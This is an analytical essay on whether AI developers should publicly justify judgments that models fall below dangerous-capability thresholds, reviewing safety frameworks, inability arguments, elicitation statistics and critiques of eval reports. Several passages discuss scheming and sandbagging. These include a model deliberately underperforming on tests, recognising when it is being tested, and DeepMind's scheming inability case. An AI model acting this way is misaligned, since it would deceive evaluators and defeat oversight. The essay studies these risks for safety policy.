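# Should AI developers publicly justify the judgment that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold?

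## What it takes to show that a model is below a danger threshold

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale. They worry most about help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Since September 2023, many have published safety frameworks, which are policies that state which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

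Most developers define their thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. No test directly measures whether help is "significant" or "meaningful", so someone has to decide which test results would meet these definitions.

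When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI requires tighter security, as well as safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and its guideline is to halt development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Anthropic at first promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead paired each threshold with its own plan and a recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. For the weapons threshold just quoted, it plans to keep its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, vetted access for trusted users and security against theft of the model. Google DeepMind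 (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added a lower tier in some areas.

The judgment that a model is below a threshold is much less visible than the judgment that it has crossed one. OpenAI sets score levels, called indicative thresholds, for its automated tests in advance. If a model's scores stay below them, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. This is the least burdensome outcome for the developer because it requires no new safeguards or delay.

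### Results, reasoning and checking

A developer can open such a judgment to the public in three ways. It can publish the tests it ran and the model's scores. It can publish the reasoning that led from those scores to the judgment. And it can let outsiders check the results and the reasoning. People often confuse these, partly because a long document full of scores looks like an explanation.

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 62% on a set of virology questions and judges the model to be below its threshold, but doesn't say what score would have changed that judgment. Readers can't tell whether 62% is reassuring or alarming. If no score would have changed the judgment, the test played no part in it.

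A developer might instead publish its verdict and say that an outside organisation has seen everything and agrees. This gives readers some reason to trust the verdict, depending on the reviewer's competence, access and independence. But if a second reviewer disagreed, readers would have no basis for deciding between them. In its terms for external review, Anthropic asks for a public report rather than just an endorsement. The report should cover the strength of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the reviewer accepts Anthropic's reasons for its redactions.

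The hardest case is a model that beats human experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting but that its developer judges safe. The score and the judgment can be consistent, because answering written questions differs from working at a bench, and the experts may have had only an hour each and no reference books. But the score is still evidence of danger, so the judgment depends entirely on the developer's reasoning. If the developer publishes the score without the reasoning, the public has evidence of danger and only an assurance that it doesn't matter.

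### The inability argument

The argument from low scores to a below-threshold judgment has a fairly standard form, which researchers borrowed from safety engineering. Operators in nuclear power and aviation have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched a possible safety case for a current AI model. They based it on the argument that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which they call an inability argument, a term they credit to Clymer and colleagues. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) then worked out this argument claim by claim for hacking.

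Inability here means that the model couldn't do the harm even with every safeguard removed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes an inability argument from a control argument, in which the model could do the harm but something stops it, and from a trustworthiness argument, in which the model could do the harm but won't. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), however, puts a model trained to refuse under the same heading as a model that is incapable "regardless of how it is modified or used". That is a mistake for a below-threshold judgment, because anyone who gets around the refusal can use the model's full ability.

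What does an inability argument take for granted? Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, drew up a list at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and proposed that regulators make developers publish and defend every item on it. Combined with the template for hacking, their list gives an argument with five premises:

1. The developer has found every serious route from the model to the harm.
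2. Every route passes through something the developer tested, so a model that fails the test cannot complete the route.
3. The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could.
4. A score under the cut-off means that the model gives no significant help.
5. The score is far enough under the cut-off to absorb any improvement before the next test.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false and suggest using probabilities as a next step. If the doubts are independent, a developer who is 90% sure of each claim should be only about 59% sure that the argument holds.

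**Is the threat model complete?** A list of routes to harm never comes with proof that nothing is missing. Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest routes, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones, and watching for novel attacks after release. They concede that harm could occur too quickly for those monitoring to respond, and that governments keep some attack methods secret. Barnett and Thiergart think completeness may be defensible for misuse, where evaluators only have to think of whatever attackers would think of. They expect it to be harder to defend, perhaps much harder, for a model acting on its own, which might notice routes that humans do not. This distinction seems right, although completeness is difficult to defend even for misuse when the attacker is a well-resourced state.

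**Is the test a necessary step towards the harm?** A model's failure on a test shows that it cannot do a harm only if the harm requires the tested skill. Google DeepMind relied heavily on this kind of premise when it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). DeepMind held that a model needs both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do such harm, and the tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

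*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), written by six outside reviewers, offers two counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In the Knight Capital failure of 2012, bad code sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither required stealth, only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls. The reviewers define severe financial harm as more than $1 billion, a threshold that CrowdStrike meets and Knight Capital does not. Both were accidents, but oversight that lets a disastrous accident through may also let through sabotage that looks like one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI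 Safety Decisions* (2026) records the same gap in another scheming argument, part of a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. It adds that the full case repaired the gap by going through the risk pathways and adding controls, which means the repaired argument no longer rests on inability alone.

**Was the elicitation adequate?** Elicitation means using tools, prompts, extra training and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in its first published test and 71% on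 a single attempt after other researchers gave it better supporting software. OpenAI also regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The best reply is that ruling out misuse doesn't require establishing an upper limit on the model's capability. Testers only have to do better than attackers, and they can use a version of the model that does not refuse and train it on the dangerous task. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep improving their methods until further effort yields little. But testers lose their advantage if the developer releases the model's weights or someone steals them. The advantage also does little against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That assessment is now dated. Anthropic's *Risk Report*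 (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes.

Goemans and colleagues would set the cut-off by experiment. They would give the same tasks to technical non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices, both using only internet search, and record each group's scores. If non-experts using the model score no higher than the non-expert range, the model has not raised them to apprentice level. The weakness is that paid study volunteers have different motives and constraints from attackers. Evaluators under commercial pressure may also pick tasks on which the model does badly.

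Even a well-founded cut-off can mislead if the developer doesn't say how many attempts the score is based on. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 independent attempts. This doesn't show that it can't do the task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.14. So at 95% confidence, the model could still succeed up to about 14% of the time, and at that rate an attacker would have a 78% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The calculation accounts only for chance. If all 20 attempts used the same poor prompt, the result doesn't limit how high the success rate could be with a better one.

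Some researchers want far stronger evidence. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives an example of an acceptable standard, which is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting it takes about 4,600 attempts per task, even if the model never succeeds. The tests measure whether a model can manipulate people, so each attempt needs a human participant, and a developer seems very unlikely to run that many.

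How evaluators count successes matters as much as the number of attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves each task in 10% of independent attempts scores 10% at pass@1 and about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) at pass@10. If the cut-off is 50%, the same model is well below it at pass@1 and well above it at pass@10.

| What the developer reports | Score | Verdict with a 50% cut-off |
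|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 10% | below |
| pass@10 | about 65% | above |

The right count depends on how easily an attacker can make and check repeated attempts. If success is easy to recognize, as with a piece of code that either breaks into a system or doesn't, ten tries take little effort and pass@10 better reflects the danger. If each try takes weeks in a laboratory, pass@1 may be fairer. Readers also can't calculate one figure from the other. A model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest also scores 10% at pass@1, but its pass@10 score is still 10%. A developer who publishes only "10%, below the cut-off" has left out how many tries the model got, which can determine whether it falls below the cut-off.

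A developer also has to show that a model is far enough below the threshold to stay there, because developers keep improving a model's tools after release and keep training successors. The usual remedy is to set a conservative cut-off, low enough that a model reaches it before becoming dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can say how wide that gap is, or whether there is one, since the warning sign and the dangerous ability might appear together. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would leave room for a sixfold increase in scale, but in October 2024 the company admitted that its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind and that it had relied on rough ones. Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's case for Gemini's safety relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and that some of these, including situational awareness, also make a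 product more useful, so the developer is working to add them. They want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would void it. A developer can also treat a threshold as met because it expects future models to reach it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met because of the models it expected to build, while judging its newest released model to be below it.

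Later work has mostly made these premises easier to inspect but no easier to defend. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) applies methods from aerospace, nuclear and automotive safety to a case about deceptive models and weapons capabilities. Barrett and colleagues, who praise DeepMind's case as unusually explicit, judged that its tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does not reliably show top human stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. But a below-threshold judgment is a claim about actual use, and they judged that the tests gave only weak support to the claim that Gemini lacks such stealth there.

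### Who has to prove what

When evidence is thin, the decision rule determines who loses. Under a rule of "no evidence of danger", the 20 failed attempts are enough for the developer, and anyone who thinks the model is dangerous must produce a successful attempt. If the rule is instead "danger ruled out", the developer has barely started, because the same 20 failures don't rule out a success rate of 14% and all five premises are still unsettled.

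A standard of "no evidence of danger" rewards poor testing. A developer that makes a few half-hearted attempts to get the model to succeed gets the same verdict as one that spends months trying, and gets it sooner. Barnett and Thiergart would require the developer to justify its assumptions, and to stop developing a high-risk system if it cannot.

Developers can sometimes meet that burden, at least for misuse, even if tests never establish a ceiling, as the same two researchers argue. If a model fails the easiest tasks by a wide margin when the testers are better equipped than any likely attacker, one can be fairly confident that it is below the threshold. The rule therefore need not condemn every harmless model along with the dangerous ones. The burden is harder to meet when a model is close to the threshold, as the leading developers' models now are. In February 2026 Anthropic judged its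 model Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Developers can take a middle course and apply the safeguards whenever they cannot rule out danger, without waiting for proof of it. Anthropic did something like this with Opus 4.6 when it published a sabotage risk report, which its policy required only for models above the threshold. OpenAI took the same course in August 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, so it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

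Applying safeguards whenever a danger can't be ruled out is a sound way to act under uncertainty. It puts the burden of doubt on the developer and removes the incentive to run weak tests, since a weak test rules nothing out. But safeguards also hinder legitimate biologists and security researchers, sometimes over a danger that may not exist, and the approach works only where adequate safeguards are available. It also doesn't solve the original problem for models released without safeguards. In those cases the developer has decided that it can rule the danger out, and that decision is an inability argument even if nobody has written it down.

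## Zach Stein-Perlman's case that labs must explain their judgments

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, alone and without funding, launched AI Lab Watch, a website that graded AI developers on safety. In *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025) he announced a rewritten version and a sister site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, on developers' dangerous-capability evaluations. Both projects now seem dormant. He warned in August 2025 that parts of the sister site were out of date. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists no issue of the AI Lab Watch newsletter after September 2025, and his forum profile describes AI Lab Watch as past work. He now researches priorities for philanthropy.

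Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) appeared on June 9, 2025. Its core argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers claim that their models are safe because tests show them to be below the danger thresholds.
2. The developers' reports mostly don't explain why the results support that judgment.
3. It would cost developers little to explain how they interpret the results and what would change their minds.
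4. So they should explain.

His only comment on the third premise is "That should be easy." He also wants better elicitation and "some hard accountability", but admits that these would burden developers more. These demands are separate, so a developer could reject both and still owe the public an explanation. The argument also needs the unstated premise that the explanation would benefit someone, and he has doubts about that.

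### The test results of mid-2025

His strongest example is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model came close to the maximum on one and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group had placed both models below its High threshold. OpenAI also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach High, as Fortune (2025) reported. But OpenAI didn't explain how it knew that o3 was on the cusp and not past it, so readers couldn't check its judgment.

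Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area because it did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for harmful help, but published results only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman points out that readers couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if stronger.

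Anthropic had just released two models together. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards to the larger one, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out dangerous abilities, and judged the smaller one, Claude Sonnet 4, to be below the threshold. It published cut-offs for many of its tests, which was more than the others did, but mostly didn't explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests determined its judgment. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is weak reassurance because a model less capable than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

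Stein-Perlman calls two of Anthropic's cut-offs absurd, including the one for a trial of whether Claude helped people plan to acquire bioweapons. Ho and Berg (2025) also found a problem with this trial in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its cut-off for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. A score that high is impossible unless the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic didn't publish the scale.

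For the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had also written that one set of biology questions was no longer a valid way to rule out danger because the model's scores were too close to the maximum. The Claude 4 report dropped this warning without comment and placed the new models below the cut-off.

For hacking, the main tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. One of OpenAI's reasons for judging its models safe was that they could not "sufficiently succeed" in the professional-level challenges. But its Deep Research model solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been sufficient. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes internal "indicators" that map test results to risk levels, so OpenAI had some rule for interpreting the 70% that its readers didn't know.

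Anthropic named two groups of network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic hacking risk. In the first, Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. For the second, which used three simulated networks, Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic considered dangerous capabilities ruled out. DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough that Stein-Perlman found its judgment plausible. He still objected that DeepMind gave no cut-off, so his complaint doesn't depend on thinking a model is dangerous.

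### Scores that were too low

Stein-Perlman also argues that developers elicit capabilities poorly, so the published scores understate what the models can do. He says his three main examples are cherry-picked because developers disclose too little for a systematic study.

Meta's case is the clearest example. The company ran hacking tests, got low scores and concluded that its models were far from dangerous. Other researchers reran the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and on one set of them the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's reasoning was wrong and would also have led it to clear a dangerous model.

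The comparison between Anthropic and METR is less clear. On part of RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21. METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic warned that the figures are not directly comparable, but if they are, changing the tester affected the score about ten times as much as changing the model did. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's weaker elicitation explains the gap between the testers, but allows that there may be an innocent explanation.

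DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to give the model several attempts instead of one and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their models a single attempt on such tasks. Anthropic had once planned to count a success in any of ten attempts, reasoning that a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved easily.

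These examples show that a published score can be far too low, but not that most are. A handful of chosen cases isn't enough to establish Stein-Perlman's broader claim that reported capabilities are "substantially" weaker than the true ones. The examples also strengthen his less demanding request, because readers can adjust for a score that is too low only if they know how the developer got it.

### Do the reports really fail to explain?

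Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, had made the same complaint before Stein-Perlman, about an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), he examined three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI used as proxies for helping someone in a laboratory. He argued that such tests would support OpenAI's judgment if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly failed them. This is a good standard, and o3's biology results don't meet it, because o3 didn't fail. If OpenAI had good grounds for its judgment, they came from other evidence.

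Righetti then helped turn the complaint into a checklist. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). Two of the criteria closely match Stein-Perlman's request. One requires developers to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and the other requires them to state what evidence would have falsified their conclusion. The checklist grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough account of bad tests on a dangerous model.

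Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two of them scored most of the tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of these were met in full. No report met the other seven, including the one on falsification. Nor did any report give a sample question or full details of elicitation. Reporting on individual tests was less complete. For any one test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23.

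They also showed how much a missing detail can matter. When they compared Gemini's scores with human scores, the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (The humans took a harder version of one test, on virology, so that comparison favours the model.) In the o3 report, OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. The test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that made it, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for ignoring it, but readers of the report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

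This evidence supports the second premise well for mid-2025, with two reservations. First, the two papers are not fully independent confirmation of the critics' view, because Righetti co-wrote both and STREAM draws heavily on his earlier checklist. Second, Reed and colleagues covered three reports, one kind of danger and one kind of test. They left out red-teaming and trials with human participants, which DeepMind and Anthropic partly relied on.

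Ho and Berg looked more widely, at eight developers. As far as they could tell, four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk. Among the developers that did report tests, models had reached or neared the top score on almost every publicly described benchmark. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In April 2026, however, SecureBio reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had scored 52%, higher than every expert who took the test. Ho and Berg found so little detail on most of the remaining evaluations that they could do little more than take the developers' word.

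Ho and Berg disagree with Stein-Perlman about what high scores mean. He writes that o3's results "seem to suggest" dangerous capabilities and "certainly don't seem to rule it out". Ho and Berg would accept only the second claim. They think a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because question-and-answer tests leave out most of the practical difficulty of making a weapon. They seem right about this, but Stein-Perlman's argument needs only the second claim.

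### Is explaining cheap?

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph example of how a developer could explain its judgment. In this invented case, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because science undergraduates score 60% and answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score would be weak evidence of danger and would lead to more tests. McCaslin and colleagues drafted examples for every criterion and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them.

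Some developers had already done much of this work. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes cut-offs for individual tests. But according to Reed and colleagues, Anthropic did not explain how the results combine into a verdict. They accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, without fixed rules. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would have raised the developer's estimate of the risk, which it could revise later.

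A developer that hasn't worked out its reasoning would find it hard to explain its judgment. It would first have to decide what its tests mean, which may take experts weeks and may show that the tests don't mean much. But it needs to do that work to make the judgment properly, so it isn't really extra work caused by publishing. Publishing does have drawbacks, such as the embarrassment of crossing a line the developer has announced and the risk that details help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer show sensitive details to an independent body that vouches for them publicly. Ho and Berg accept that the risk of helping attackers probably explains some of the omissions, but they doubt that it explains all of them, since developers also omit facts that seem harmless, such as the range of a scoring scale.

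### Replies to the argument

An unexplained judgment can still be correct. OpenAI may have been right about o3, and Stein-Perlman's evidence doesn't prove otherwise. This limits what he can conclude about the models, but his request that labs explain their judgments still stands, because he is asking for a way to tell correct judgments from lucky or convenient ones.

One commenter on his post defended the high cut-offs. The commenter argued that current tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or to learn as it goes, and that these abilities account for much of the difference between test scores and practical usefulness. A model might therefore have to score very high before it could help anyone much. Skeptics about biological risk make a similar point about hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. This may well be true, and it would justify a high cut-off, but a developer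 could state this reason in two sentences and others could then dispute it. The same commenter considered Anthropic's lack of transparency a problem, and couldn't see how the company had cleared Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4. A high cut-off also has a drawback, because a model that scores just below it has not clearly failed the test.

Stein-Perlman himself writes, under the heading "So what?", that dangerous-capability evaluations may not matter much. He doesn't expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or releases in practice, and he doesn't really see them helping governments either. If he is right, better explanations would inform the public about decisions that developers had made on other grounds.

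Evaluations have a slightly better record than Stein-Perlman suggests. Less than three weeks before his post, Anthropic had put stronger safeguards on Opus 4 because its tests no longer let it rule out the danger, a decision that Ho and Berg thought largely justified. One decision doesn't show that tests usually matter, and Anthropic might have acted on its general sense of the model's abilities. But it does show that a developer can find a below-threshold judgment too weak to rely on. Developers may be more likely to notice this if they have to write down their reasons.

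A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post asked why companies would do any of this voluntarily, given that failing companies report only what benefits them until they collapse. This is a fair reason to doubt that labs will explain their judgments, but people can still ask them to.

### After August 2025

Within three months the first premise needed narrowing. On August 27, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Stein-Perlman observed that four developers now said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities:

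| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May) and Opus 4.1 (August) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent (July) and GPT-5 (August) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) |
| xAI | Grok 4 (released in July, announcement in August) |

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry even though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. For models treated this way, safety against biological misuse now depended on filters that block harmful answers and on security that stops anyone from stealing the model. The more pressing question became whether these safeguards worked. Stein-Perlman found the evidence decent for Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters and poor for much of the rest.

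Below-threshold judgments still mattered for three models of the previous generation, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, whose developers held that they lacked dangerous biology capabilities and so didn't need robust safeguards. The four developers' new position also included a below-threshold judgment. They held that their best models could substantially help extremists to make biological weapons, but could not substantially help states to do so.

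Such judgments also mattered for AI research. Anthropic's policy at the time called for security against theft by states once AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and DeepMind's plans reserved the highest security level for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. When each developer would adopt its most expensive protections therefore depended on its own judgment of whether its models could do this research yet. Stein-Perlman considered theft of future models a much larger danger than misuse of current ones through a company's own service.

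## How much reasoning each developer publishes

A full explanation of a below-threshold judgment would state what score would have changed the judgment, how the results led to it, and what later evidence would reverse it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each explained parts of some judgments well. Both were less clear about models' ability to do AI research, where they were running out of useful tests and crossing the threshold would have required the most expensive safeguards.

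### Anthropic on automated AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Because that judgment was so subjective, Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report covers the most immediate risks from a model with bad goals and how Anthropic reduced them.

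In that document, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous coherent goals and wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Its argument also relied on monitoring and security, so it is mainly a trustworthiness argument with some elements of a control argument. It helps readers judge whether the model was safe to use, rather than how close it was to doing a junior researcher's job.

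The evidence on that second question was thin. Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the tests had become too easy for the model and that the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections. Even in the second, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The survey was very small and outsiders can't check the staff's impressions, although people who use a model every day may be the best judges of what it can do.

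Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger, it must describe how the harm could happen, the test results and other evidence, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and report notable departures from the practices described in its previous report. These reports can reveal facts that are awkward for the company. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had taken place over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

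But the required contents of a Risk Report do not include a cut-off set in advance or a statement of what would reverse a verdict. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A Risk Report can therefore contain a lot of reasoning and still omit the two items on the STREAM checklist that come closest to Stein-Perlman's request.

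### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic has also replaced the AI research threshold. Under the current policy, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled or is expected to double, plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.

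Doubling progress means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 in a year (3 from more computing power times 3 from better algorithms), so doubled progress multiplies it by about 81. Replacing every researcher is also much harder than replacing only the junior ones. When Anthropic now says that a model is below its AI research threshold, it is using a different threshold from the one it used for Opus 4.6.

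The August report gives something close to a cut-off for the first route. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The score that marks replacement is 85%, according to The Innermost Loop's newsletter post *Welcome to August 15, 2026* (2026). Readers can see from these figures that the best model was about 22 points short and that the gap was shrinking quickly.

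For the second route, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, although it thought its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Zinner recounts that METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed from it that the factor was so close to 2. In the example above, the effective scale grows about 76-fold in a year at a factor of 1.97, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2.

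In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. Anthropic's public position then moved quickly, mostly in filings for its planned sale of shares:

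| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Share filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
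| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner found no separate announcement of the final step in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing doesn't state which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Counting expected progress is the cautious choice, because by the time a benchmark shows a faster trend, the research that produced it is already done. But counting it makes the judgment depend on forecasts that readers haven't seen.

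Some outsiders thought the threshold had already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. For similar reasons, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

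METR's own test of Mythos 5.2 points the other way, at least for the first route. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate AI research. These findings are compatible because a company can progress twice as fast with models that are nowhere near replacing its whole research staff. The second route concerns a company's pace across several models, so it isn't obvious what it means for a single model to be below that threshold.

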